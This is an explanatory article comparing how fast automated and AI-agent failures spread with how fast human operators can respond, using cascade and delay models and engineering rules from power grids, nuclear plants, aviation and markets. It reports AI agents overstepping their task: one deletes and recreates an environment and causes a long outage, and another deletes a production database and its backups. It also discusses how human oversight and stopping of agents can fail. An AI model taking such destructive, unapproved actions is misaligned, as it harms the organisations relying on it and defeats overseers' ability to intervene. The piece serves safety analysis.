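# Machine-speed failures and human response time

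## The argument and the times it compares

A machine-speed failure is a breakdown in an automated system that does damage faster than the people in charge can stop it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a modest example from an Australian telecommunications firm, whose incident-management bot kept sending out field technicians by mistake. The bot went on dispatching while staff tried to stop it, and halting it did not call back the people and equipment already on the move.

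Engineers have planned for fast failures in power grids, chemical plants and stock exchanges for decades. AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out their own steps, have given the worry a more general form:

1. Failures among connected machines spread at the machines' pace. In a cascade, where one part's breakdown causes others to break down in turn, no step waits for a person.
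2. People need a minimum time to respond. Practice and better displays can shorten it, but nobody reads an alarm, works out its cause and finds the right control in no time at all.
3. AI agents add connections between systems that used to be separate, and they take over steps that people used to do at their own speed.
4. So some failures will be over, or beyond repair, before anyone can act.

The conclusion already holds without AI. Researchers have catalogued stock-market price swings that lasted less than a second, too short for any trader to interrupt. AI agents are supposed to make such failures more common and spread them to more of ordinary life. The argument about AI is therefore a claim about a trend, which a single spectacular failure does little to support.

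The conclusion is also only about people. Automatic protection is a device or rule, such as a household circuit breaker, that acts on a measured condition without waiting for a person, so it can work as fast as the machines. If every fast failure had suitable automatic protection, the premises could all be true and little harm would follow.

### Operators and agents

An operator is a person responsible for supervising an automated system and stepping in when it fails. Examples include an engineer in a power company's control room and the programmer on call when a website goes down at night.

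*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a system that works in a loop. It plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the software tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. The language model does the planning, and the software around it turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense because it has no such loop.

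*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the deployment and autonomy of AI agents rose sharply in 2025 and that the trend continued into early 2026. When agents interact, the output of one often becomes the input of the next, so errors can grow along the way and become hard to detect or trace to a source. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) covers this problem among the risks of supervising many agents.

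More agents do not necessarily mean more connections between them, though. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations had many agents but rarely linked them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that hand sub-tasks to several worker agents at once. Agents also interact by accident, through a shared document or calendar, or when a customer sends a personal agent to use a company's service. The company can then switch off its own agent but not the customer's. The claim that agents add connections is plausible but partly a forecast.

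### Five stages and one window

Response time is the total time people need to deal with a failure. It has five stages, which are easiest to see in a plain industrial case, a storage tank that is filling too fast because a valve has stuck:

- **Detect.** The level alarm sounds and the operator registers it.
- **Understand.** The operator works out that the reading is real and that the inlet valve is the trouble.
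- **Decide.** The operator chooses to shut a backup valve, which will halt the delivery.
- **Act.** The operator sends the command.
- **Take effect.** The backup valve closes and the flow stops.

People often leave out the last stage, in which the intervention takes effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but nothing after that. Safety engineers have reason to treat the last stage separately. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the British safety regulator, HSE, expects an alarm guarding against a major accident to come with sensing equipment, an operator's response, and output equipment that carries the response through to the plant. The telecommunications staff had acted, but their action did not take effect.

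Against response time stands the intervention window: the time between the start of a failure and the point after which stopping it no longer prevents serious harm. Process engineers use a close counterpart. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, repeats the international standard's definition, which is the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. Intervention works only if the five stages together fit inside the window:

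*detect + understand + decide + act + take effect ≤ intervention window*

Suppose the tank will overflow 20 minutes after the valve sticks. The operator notices the alarm at minute 8, spends 6 minutes ruling out a faulty gauge, and takes 1 minute to decide and 1 to send the command. The backup valve then needs 5 minutes to close. That makes 21 minutes, so the tank overflows even though nobody was slow at any stage.

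Nuclear engineers routinely do this calculation. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* takes the time from the initiating event to the moment when action stops being useful. It then subtracts the time until a cue arrives, the time for diagnosis and planning, and the time to carry out the action, which leaves the margin. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls for plants to show by timed demonstration that people can complete manual actions during a fire before its consequences arrive.

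Three complications affect how to read the inequality. The stages can overlap, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, so adding them up may overstate the total. For example, one engineer can prepare the shutdown while another is still looking for the cause. A precautionary stop, which halts a process before anyone knows what is wrong, removes most of the understanding stage from the sum. The tank operator who shuts the backup valve on the first alarm finishes at minute 15, with 5 minutes to spare, but will sometimes halt a delivery because of a bad gauge. Finally, stopping the source of a failure may leave earlier harm in place, as when an agent is switched off after it has sent customer records to a stranger.

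The length of the window also depends on what one counts as serious harm. The telecommunications firm had a day to respond if it could tolerate a day of wasted callouts, but only minutes if sending one technician to the wrong place could leave an emergency unattended. People who agree on every timestamp in an incident can therefore still disagree about whether anyone had time to prevent serious harm.

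### Detection, mitigation and recovery

Public claims about fast failures often confuse different lengths of time. Three of these times are measured from the start of the failure. Detection time runs until a person or a monitor detects the failure. Mitigation time runs until the harm stops growing, even if the cause remains. Recovery time runs until normal service is back.

The time available to stop a failure can differ greatly from the time needed to recover from it. Wang and colleagues recount how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug in December 2025, decided to delete and recreate a software environment and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. That figure is roughly the recovery time. An engineer might have had only seconds to block the deletion, so the length of the outage doesn't show that either the failure or the human response was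 slow.

The gap can also occur between detection and mitigation. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in mid-2025 in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and a second agent created an empty file with the list's name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. People had detected the failure well before someone intervened to end the search.

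"Detection" is also ambiguous, since a monitor may log a fault in a second and an operator may read the log an hour later. The term "operator response time" can mislead too. In EEMUA's *Operator Response Time*, it means the time available to the operator between the alarm and the moment when action is required. A figure of ten minutes in that sense is how long the operator has to respond, not evidence that any operator has responded in ten minutes.

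### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most cautious version of the argument and the one with the widest backing. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. The report says that agent failures can do more harm than those of other AI systems because people have "fewer chances to intervene", and that errors can spread and grow as agents interact. Agents built on the same underlying model may also fail in the same way at once. The report adds that evidence of such failures among deployed multi-agent systems is still limited.

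The reasoning is mostly about autonomy and only indirectly about speed. An ordinary chatbot produces text for a person to review, while an agent acts without that review. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that worked as slowly as a clerk if nobody approved its work. An organisation can therefore respond to the problem by restoring an approval step.

Reid and colleagues argue that a failure can cascade through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene, and overwhelm supervision designed for human-paced escalation. They would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions but still have people review the irreversible and unfamiliar ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on critical infrastructure, calls this problem the "speed-oversight gap", in which AI systems decide faster than people can monitor, check and approve, leaving periods when actions go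 unobserved or become irreversible.

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who work on AI ethics, warn that human approval will be ineffective unless designers and users change their habits, according to *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?* on the Polish science site KopalniaWiedzy.pl. For security teams that expect to run thousands of agents, TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) describes human approval of actions as a common safeguard but not always the right one.

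The strongest claims come from commentators. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that no person or group could follow what more than perhaps ten agents are doing, and he wants large swarms outlawed. He gives no measurement to support that number. Stopping all the agents is also easier than following each one, so a person who cannot follow them may still be able to stop them. Emre Kazim goes further in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), arguing that human oversight is already failing and that failures cascade before people realise anything is wrong. Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells tools for governing AI, and he urges technology leaders to invest in such tools. His examples of cascades, which include flash crashes, runaway advertising budgets and automated account lockouts, are mostly failures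 of older automation, and he gives no response times. They support the claim that machines can act faster than people can respond, which few would dispute, but they provide little evidence that AI agents are making the problem worse.

### Reasons for doubt

Language-model agents are slow by the standards of automation. A trading program can react in well under a thousandth of a second, whereas an agent must run a large model at every step, which commonly takes seconds or longer. Replacing a conventional program with an agent may therefore lengthen the time people have to intervene, though replacing a person with one will usually shorten it. Even an agent that plans slowly can issue a command that does damage quickly. Wang and colleagues include a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

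Many failures are also slow enough that speed hardly matters. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents with AI systems. They found 152 in which an error went unnoticed before it affected later actions or other people, and 60 in which people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it in time. Among systems that worked with high autonomy, the second kind was more common, with 54 incidents against 38. Not all of those 54 were a matter of speed. In one, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after a deceptive request, with no approval step between the request and the export. An incident can count in both categories, and the counts reflect what journalists and others chose to report, so Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from their relative size.

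People may also have enough time to respond and still not know what to do with it. Reid and colleagues distinguish overload from failures of sensemaking, which is the work of building an explanation from incomplete and conflicting signals. Reviewers may face too many decisions per hour, or they may have every log and still be unable to reconstruct what happened because the reasoning is scattered across many agents. Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects failures of sensemaking in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). In the incident he predicts, a company lets AI agents respond first to faults, and the agents meet one they cannot fix and make it worse. People join late and have to make sense of both the original fault and the agents' behaviour, perhaps while the agents are still trying to fix it.

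On the five-stage account, this is still partly a problem of time, because understanding is one of the stages and a confused operator can spend the whole window on it. A longer window helps an operator who is merely slow. But if the operator cannot tell from the logs why the agents acted as they did, an extra hour may not help, and the only option left is a precautionary stop, which works only if the agents obey it.

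## Simple models of spread and delay

The harm from a slow response depends on how the damage grows while people are responding. Losses may accumulate at a steady rate, a failure may keep doubling, or a single act may do all the harm at once. A 30-minute response can be tolerable in one of these cases and useless in another.

### Steady loss

Suppose a faulty billing agent pays out wrong refunds at $1,000 a minute. The arithmetic is a simple product:

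*damage = rate of loss × response time*

If a failure loses money at a constant $1,000 a minute, a 30-minute response costs $30,000 and a 15-minute response costs $15,000. The trading firm Knight Capital lost money in roughly this way in 2012, when its software kept placing unwanted orders until staff stopped it.

Halving the rate of loss reduces the total loss as much as halving the response time. If a fault issues refunds at $1,000 a minute, capping them at $500 a minute halves the loss, and the cap works even when no one is awake to respond.

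### Spread that doubles

Now let the failure pass from system to system. If it starts in one system and the number of affected systems doubles every *d* minutes, then after *t* minutes:

*number affected = 2^(t/d)*

Suppose a failure starts in one of 10,000 connected systems, the number of failed systems doubles at a constant rate, and a response takes effect after 30 minutes. Thirteen doublings give 8,192 failed systems, so full spread takes about 13.3 doublings. If the doubling time is about 2.3 minutes (30 divided by 13.3) or less, all the systems will have failed by the time the response takes effect. If the doubling time is ten minutes, only 8 will have failed.

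| Doubling time | Affected after 30 minutes | Affected after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 | about 3 |
| 5 minutes | 64 | 8 |
| 3 minutes | 1,024 | 32 |
| 2 minutes | all 10,000 | about 181 |
| 1 minute | all 10,000 | all 10,000 |

Halving the response time halves a loss that grows at a constant rate, but it reduces a loss that doubles at regular intervals to its square root, as in the fall from 1,024 systems to 32. Faster response helps most within a fairly narrow range of doubling times. Both response times are good enough when the loss doubles every ten minutes, and both are too slow when it doubles every minute. Disagreements about whether faster operators are worth paying for may therefore come from different assumptions about the doubling time.

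Researchers have measured doubling times for computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. At that pace, all 10,000 systems would fail in under two minutes. The Code Red worm of 2001 had a doubling time of about 37 minutes, so responders who took 30 minutes would have found fewer than two failed systems.

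Many sites began filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards. The filters relieved congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. Both worms show how fast a failure can spread through a network, but they were built to spread, and an accidental error may travel much more slowly among AI agents.

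### One irreversible act

An agent can do serious harm without any spread, for example by deleting the only copy of a database or sending a confidential file to the wrong customer. The intervention window closes when the agent acts, so a response one minute later is about as useless as one the next day.

Systems with less autonomy can also leave people no time to intervene. Wang and colleagues found only a few incidents in which people had no chance to stop such a system in time, and in most of them the output reached its audience in the same step that produced it.

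Faster operators cannot help here, so the safeguard, such as an approval step or a holding period, has to come before the act. If a bulk deletion takes effect only after 24 hours, the response window grows from zero to a day, which is long enough for an ordinary human response. Sienicki and Sienicki note that some safeguards prevent hazardous actions without anyone first detecting a specific danger. For example, an agent without permission to touch the backups cannot delete them, however its reasoning has gone wrong.

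Real failures can combine these forms of damage, as when an irreversible deletion causes an outage that costs money by the hour.

### Which stage to shorten

Better monitoring, a common answer to fast failures, shortens only the first of the five stages of response. Suppose the 30 minutes consist of 2 minutes to detect the failure, 15 to understand it, 5 to decide, 3 to act and 5 for the action to take effect. A monitor that is twice as fast saves one minute, so the billing agent costs $29,000 instead of $30,000.

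Saving a minute has a larger effect when the failure is doubling. With a three-minute doubling time, saving one minute cuts the number of failed systems from 1,024 to about 813. Instant detection would still leave about 645, whereas halving the time needed to understand the failure would leave about 181. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, includes this mitigation delay in its model of defence. Detection and mitigation must both be finished before the harm occurs, which limits the gain from faster detection.

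The advice reverses if a fault goes unnoticed for 25 of the 30 minutes. An organisation therefore needs to know how long each stage of its response takes before it buys a better alarm.

### Correcting too hard, too late

So far the response has been a single stop. Many supervisors instead make repeated adjustments, for example to a temperature, a power flow or a queue of work, and a delay can turn those adjustments into a source of trouble. The simplest model is:

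*x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ)*

The error *x* is the distance from the target, *k* is the strength of the correction and *τ* is the delay. The equation means that the supervisor corrects now for the error that existed *τ* minutes ago. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out how the outcome depends on the delay. With the strength of the correction included, the product *kτ* decides the matter:

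- Up to 1/e, or about 0.37, the error shrinks without overshooting.
- Between 0.37 and π/2, or about 1.57, the error overshoots and swings back and forth, but the swings die down.
- Above π/2, the swings grow.

With a ten-minute delay, correction settles only if *k*, the rate at which the supervisor removes the observed error, is below about 0.157 per minute. To avoid any overshoot, *k* has to stay below about 0.037 per minute.

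A queue should hold 500 jobs but has held 600 for some time. The supervisor's dashboard is ten minutes out of date, and she corrects at 20% of the displayed error per minute, so *kτ* is 2. The queue falls by 20 jobs a minute and reaches its target after 5 minutes, but the dashboard still shows 600, so she keeps cutting. The queue bottoms out at 350 jobs in minute 15 and then climbs to about 708 in minute 34, which is worse than at the start. If she had corrected half as hard, the queue would have dipped to 450 and then settled at 500.

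The limits are tighter when the error grows on its own. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) shows that if an error grows at rate *ρ*, correcting in proportion to the observed error cannot work once the delay reaches 1/*ρ*. With a ten-minute delay, such corrections cannot control an error that doubles in less than about 6.9 minutes. If the error grows more slowly, at 5% a minute (doubling about every 14 minutes), then with the same delay the supervisor has to correct at more than 5% a minute to overcome the growth but less than about 13% to avoid widening swings.

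Kunisch and Rodrigues propose acting on a forecast of the system's state when the action takes effect. This requires a model that can predict the system well enough, which an operator facing an unfamiliar failure may not have. Stopping the process completely also avoids the problem, since nobody has to keep adjusting it.

Supervisors with different delays may also act on the same system at the same time. In *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, Bernard and Crauste (2014) prove that such a system is stable whenever it would be stable with a single delay equal to the average. The average delay therefore gives a safe estimate of stability.

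Replacing the human supervisor with an AI agent does not remove the delay. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) add up the time an agent spends sensing, reasoning, calling tools and changing its plan. The longer the total, the longer the agent must wait between changes of strategy for their proof of stability to hold. The condition is conservative, so an agent that violates it may still be stable. In simulations of a simple system, though, the boundary between stable and unstable behaviour moved in the predicted direction as delay increased.

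### When only the machines speed up

In the podcast episode *Anders Sandberg on the Ethics of Time Compression in Computing* (2016), Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed the ethics of speeding up computational tasks. The models above show why a gap between fast and slow processes can be dangerous. If a failure runs ten times faster while people respond at the same speed, a loss that accumulates steadily is ten times as large by the time they respond. A failure that doubled every ten minutes now doubles every minute, so people who respond after 30 minutes find 10,000 failed systems instead of 8.

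In these models, the harm depends on how long the response takes relative to how fast the failure spreads. If the failure and the response both become ten times faster, the response arrives after 3 minutes, when 8 systems have failed, as before.

*Relic* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents as a standing organisation, reports this kind of gap from walkthroughs with users. A clearer interface helped people understand what was happening, but the agents' work sometimes advanced while a person was still deliberating. The person could pause the agents through the interface, which closed the gap by slowing the agents to human speed. If every consequential decision needs a pause, the organisation loses much of the speed that made agents attractive. The walkthroughs were meant to guide the design, so they are better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is.

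### What the doubling model leaves out

Doubling cannot continue once most systems have failed, because the failure increasingly reaches systems that are already down. In the standard model of an epidemic with random contacts, only about half of the 10,000 systems have failed by the time pure doubling would have reached them all. For 99% to fail within 30 minutes, the initial doubling time has to be about 1.5 minutes instead of 2.3. This slowdown makes the threshold less sharp, but it comes too late to save most of the systems.

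Physical limits can slow a failure earlier. Copies of the Slammer worm sent so much traffic that they competed for bandwidth, and the worm's spread slowed after about three minutes. A firewall or a separate network can block a failure's path.

Many failures stop before they spread far. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) models a blackout as a process in which each outage causes a random number of further outages. If that number averages less than one, the cascade always dies out. With an average of 0.8, for instance, one initial outage leads on average to five outages in total, including itself.

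*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to unsafe behaviour that spreads between AI agents. The average number of others that each affected agent affects depends on how often it passes the behaviour on, how likely recipients are to adopt it, and how long the agent stays active before it recovers or someone isolates it. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent passes on a bad plan every ten minutes and half the recipients adopt it. If isolation takes 30 minutes, each affected agent affects 1.5 others on average and the failure can keep growing. If isolation takes 15 minutes, the average is 0.75 and the failure dies out after about four agents. Wu and colleagues did not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade, and they leave measuring the real rates to future work.

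The time people have to respond depends on whether they isolate failed systems one by one or block the failure everywhere at once. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated both defences against a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines. Blocking each infected machine worked only if the reaction took less than 20 minutes, roughly the time an infected machine needed to find its next victim. Blocking the worm's recognisable content everywhere worked if the reaction took less than about two hours. Against a worm that probed for victims 100 times faster, even content blocking required a reaction within about two minutes.

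Luck also affects how fast a worm spreads, because a few early hits can give it a head start. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of machines on average, but in the worst 5% of outbreaks it had infected at least 80%.

Real networks are also uneven. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models security breaches that spread through a company's systems. In the model, a small outbreak dies out if containment is faster than a measure of how strongly the whole network passes it on. This measure, the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections, can differ greatly between networks with the same average number of links per system. It is 2 for 101 systems in a ring, each linked to two neighbours. If 100 of them instead all connect to one central hub, the average is still about two links each, but the measure is 10, so containment has to be five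 times as fast.

In Faghani's simulation of a hub-dominated network, doubling repair capacity reduced the risk score to 0.657, while weakening every link by 60% left the score at 0.828. Doing both gave the lowest score, 0.623. These results don't support Faghani's conclusion that cutting or weakening links can limit spread more than faster repair does in networks with large hubs.

A fast reaction also cannot make up for unfiltered paths. In one simulation in *Internet Quarantine*, the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered worm traffic, covering about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines. A worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red still infected at least 18% of those machines through the remaining paths, however quickly the providers reacted.

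## What engineering rules assume about human response time

Engineers assign fast disturbances to automatic protection and slow ones to people, a practice called time-scale separation. Several industries have written this division into numerical rules, but few of the numbers come from measuring how quickly operators respond.

### The layers of a power grid

When a tree touches a high-voltage line, protective relays detect the short circuit by measuring current and voltage. They open the circuit breakers at both ends of the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. No operator is involved, because the current could wreck equipment before anyone read an alarm.

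The next layer works in seconds. If a large power station suddenly shuts down, the grid has too little generation, and the frequency of its alternating current starts to fall. Governors on the other generators sense the fall and raise their output. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency below normal. If the governors cannot stop the fall, other relays disconnect blocks of customers.

Restoring the balance between generation and demand takes minutes. Automatic generation control handles much of it. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, defines this control system in its *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2008) as equipment that adjusts an area's generation from a central location. Operators can also call up reserve power stations. NERC gives them 15 minutes to restore the balance after they lose a large generator.

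Operators have longer to deal with overloads, because an overloaded line takes minutes to heat up and sag. The most serious limits protect the wider grid from instability and cascades. NERC's *Transmission Operations* forbids operators to exceed such a limit continuously for longer than the time set for it. The definition in *Order Granting Clarification* (2008), from the US energy regulator FERC, describes this time as the longest the violation can last before the risk to the wider grid becomes unacceptable, and caps it at 30 minutes. The cap therefore limits how long the grid is at risk, whether or not operators can respond that quickly.

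NERC also requires an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. An overload that began just after one assessment could reach its time limit before the next, so operators depend on the monitoring that the same standard requires between assessments.

The layers can fail when a slow problem sets off a fast one. A line may take 20 minutes to sag into a tree, but once relays disconnect it, its power shifts to neighbouring lines almost at once. If those lines then overload and disconnect too, the cascade can spread faster than operators can respond. Their best chance to intervene is while the first line is still sagging, when little seems to be happening.

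### Time limits in other industries

Rules elsewhere give people anything from a few seconds to half an hour, for different reasons:

| Setting | Time allowed | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plants | About 30 minutes with no operator action needed | A judgement that errors are likeliest just after a fault |
| Boron dilution in US reactors | At least 15 minutes after the alarm, or 30 during refuelling | A regulator's minimum for diagnosing and stopping the dilution |
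| Process plants | Varies | How long the process takes to become hazardous |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 seconds to start a manoeuvre | How soon the aircraft will meet |
| US stock markets | 5-minute pause for one stock, 15-minute halt for the market | A choice by exchanges and regulators |

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to keep a nuclear plant safe for about 30 minutes after a fault without help from operators. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) states that this figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. ONR reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes right after a fault, when they are under stress and face many alarms without a clear picture of the plant. The rule makes designers provide automatic protection, such as enough cooling water, to cover that period.

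A design can fail the rule even when the operators would probably be fast enough. Suppose they need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 8 to open some valves, which must be open by minute 35. They would finish at minute 20. Under ONR's rule, however, the safety analysis cannot assume any operator action before minute 30, so in the analysis the valves open at minute 38, which is too late. The designer then has to automate the valves, make the plant last longer without operator action, or make a special case for the earlier action.

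The rules also differ on when the 30 minutes begin. ONR's guidance counts from when the plant alerts the operators, whereas the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that starts the trouble. If the alert comes ten minutes after that event, the European rule leaves operators only 20 minutes. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps the 30 minutes but counts them "from the fault".

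Operators may start a safety system early, but the plant's design should prevent them from switching off one that is responding correctly. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver, for example, is already at the controls, faces only a few obvious faults, and can make the crane safe by stopping it. The driver needs little time to understand the fault because a precautionary stop is always the right response.

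The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has set how much time operators should have to respond to particular accidents. In a boron dilution, water with too little boron, which absorbs neutrons, enters a reactor and can restart the chain reaction. The NRC wants at least 15 minutes between the alarm and that restart, or 30 during refuelling. Many older plants had no distinct alarm for this accident. In *Inadvertent Boron Dilution Events* (1985), NRC staff thought it imprudent to assume that operators at those plants would recognise the dilution and act in time.

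A plant owner who relies on a short response time needs evidence that operators can meet it. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how the owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey changed the way operators switched emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water. The new procedure assumed that they had 11.3 minutes after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that they could finish in time in the worst case, when a valve failed to close by itself. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews' trials had left out the extra steps it required. The owner's analysis had also ignored the time that plausible mistakes would add.

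The NRC's reviewers relied partly on an American Nuclear Society standard that allowed operators to perform a safety action only if a single wrong manipulation would not push the plant beyond its design requirements. The standard's current version, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), sets out how to calculate, validate and track the time such actions need.

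In process plants, chemical engineers count an alarm as a safeguard only if the operator can complete the whole response before the process becomes hazardous. They have no standard number of minutes for this, so an alarm may qualify on a slow-filling tank but not on a fast chemical reaction.

Under IEC 61511, the international standard for process safety, engineers may assume that an alarm running through the plant's ordinary control system, together with the operator who responds to it, makes an accident at most ten times rarer. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in ten years, they can claim no better than one overflow in a hundred years. To claim a larger reduction, they need a more reliable safeguard or an additional one.

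**Collision avoidance.** Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. The instruction typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other. The system's designers assume that pilots start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds of the instruction, or within 2.5 seconds if the system later strengthens or reverses it.

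Five seconds is a realistic allowance because the system has already detected the danger, identified it and chosen a response, so the pilots only have to act. The systems on the two aircraft also coordinate, so one crew climbs while the other descends. International rules tell pilots to follow the system's order even if an air traffic controller contradicts it, so they don't have to decide which to obey when there is no time to do so.

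US stock exchanges keep each stock's trades within a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index normally halts the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day.

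The band takes effect immediately, without anyone having to decide. The pause gives people time to find out whether news or a faulty program moved the price. Some pauses are too short for that, such as the five-second pause in futures trading during the crash of May 2010.

### The 737 MAX assumption

Boeing tested how pilots would respond to a fault in the 737 MAX, but its simulator left out much of what they would see and hear during a real fault. The fault involved MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. MCAS was meant to act when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, but a wrong reading from a single sensor could also trigger it.

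NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and would follow memorised procedures. Federal guidance allowed these assumptions, which used the word "immediate" instead of a limit in seconds that could be checked.

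The assumptions affected the aircraft's design as well as the pilots' training. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classed unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". Lower hazard classes have less demanding safety requirements, so optimistic assumptions about human response can lead engineers to build in less protection.

In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the bad sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the real flights, a bad reading also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall. It triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

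Three crews met this combination, and each responded differently:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. He turned the power back on, the problem returned, and he cut it again. They landed safely.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, though not fully towards the end. All 189 people on board died.
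- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the captain began to counter the first push about three seconds after it ended. The crew then cut the power, but the nose was still being forced down and they had to keep pulling. Half a minute before impact, the recorder showed signs that the power was back on, and MCAS pushed again. All 157 people on board died.

The pilots on these flights often countered MCAS within seconds of it pushing the nose down, so slow reflexes do not explain what happened. MCAS could push again five seconds later. To stop it, the pilots had to recognise a runaway stabiliser among several competing alerts and choose the right procedure. Cutting power to the stabiliser motor prevented further pushes but did not undo the earlier ones.

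The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers consider the effect of all possible cockpit alerts and indications, and that regulators develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots' responses. It also wanted displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. The NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions in its report, leaving that to the accident investigations. The report is therefore stronger evidence of a gap in the certification than of why each crew acted as it did.

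### Which conditions hold for software agents

These rules depend on conditions that software agents only partly meet. One is that the system has a known safe state, such as a crane being stopped. A reactor still needs cooling after its chain reaction ends, but engineers have worked out in advance how to provide it. ONR's draft principles call for equipment that is inherently safe or defaults to a safe state when it fails.

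Whether an agent can stop safely depends on its task. A coding agent working on a private copy of a program can usually stop at any moment without harm. But an agent moving customer accounts between two databases may leave some accounts in both and others in neither if it stops partway. Programmers can often group such steps so that either all or none take effect, but they cannot undo an email that has already reached a customer. If an agent keeps an online service running, stopping the agent may cause an outage.

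Software also lacks a known physical time constant. Engineers can estimate in advance how fast a line will heat or a tank will fill, but an agent might spend an hour reading files and then delete a database in seconds. The time available to intervene depends on what the agent's permissions let it do next, so a company cannot set one response time for all the agent's work.

Stock markets show that rules can give people time to respond where physics does not. A holding period can do the same for an agent's payments, but it delays every payment it covers, while a price band interferes only when prices move unusually far. To copy the price band, a company needs a measurable sign of trouble, and a harmful payment may look just like an ordinary one.

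Clear authority is easier to arrange within one organisation than between several, because a company cannot switch off a customer's agent, even when that agent and the company's own are making the same mistake together.

Separate companies can work under a common authority, as they do on the power grid. NERC requires power stations to obey a grid operator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A power station that cannot comply must tell the grid operator. When operating limits differ, grid operators must use the stricter one, so they don't have to resolve the disagreement during an emergency. These duties are enforceable and apply to a known set of companies, whereas agents that meet through an online marketplace may have owners who have never heard of each other.

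Finally, the nuclear time limits cover faults that designers have anticipated, and ONR applies its 30-minute rule to those that the plant's design must withstand. For more severe accidents, ONR advises considerable caution about claims that operators will act early, because operators' experience of such accidents comes only from exercises and limited simulators. Companies give agents open-ended work partly because nobody can list every situation in advance, which also makes it hard to anticipate every failure.

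A company can still run drills to time how quickly its staff stop an agent. If stopping is safe whatever has gone wrong, the times should apply fairly well to unfamiliar failures, as they do for the crane driver. The drills would need to include the misleading alerts and side effects of a real failure, which Boeing's simulator tests left out.

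## Experiments and control-room studies of operators

People who have to press a button when a light comes on usually do it in about a quarter of a second. They know in advance what will happen and what to do about it, so the task leaves out the work of understanding and deciding.

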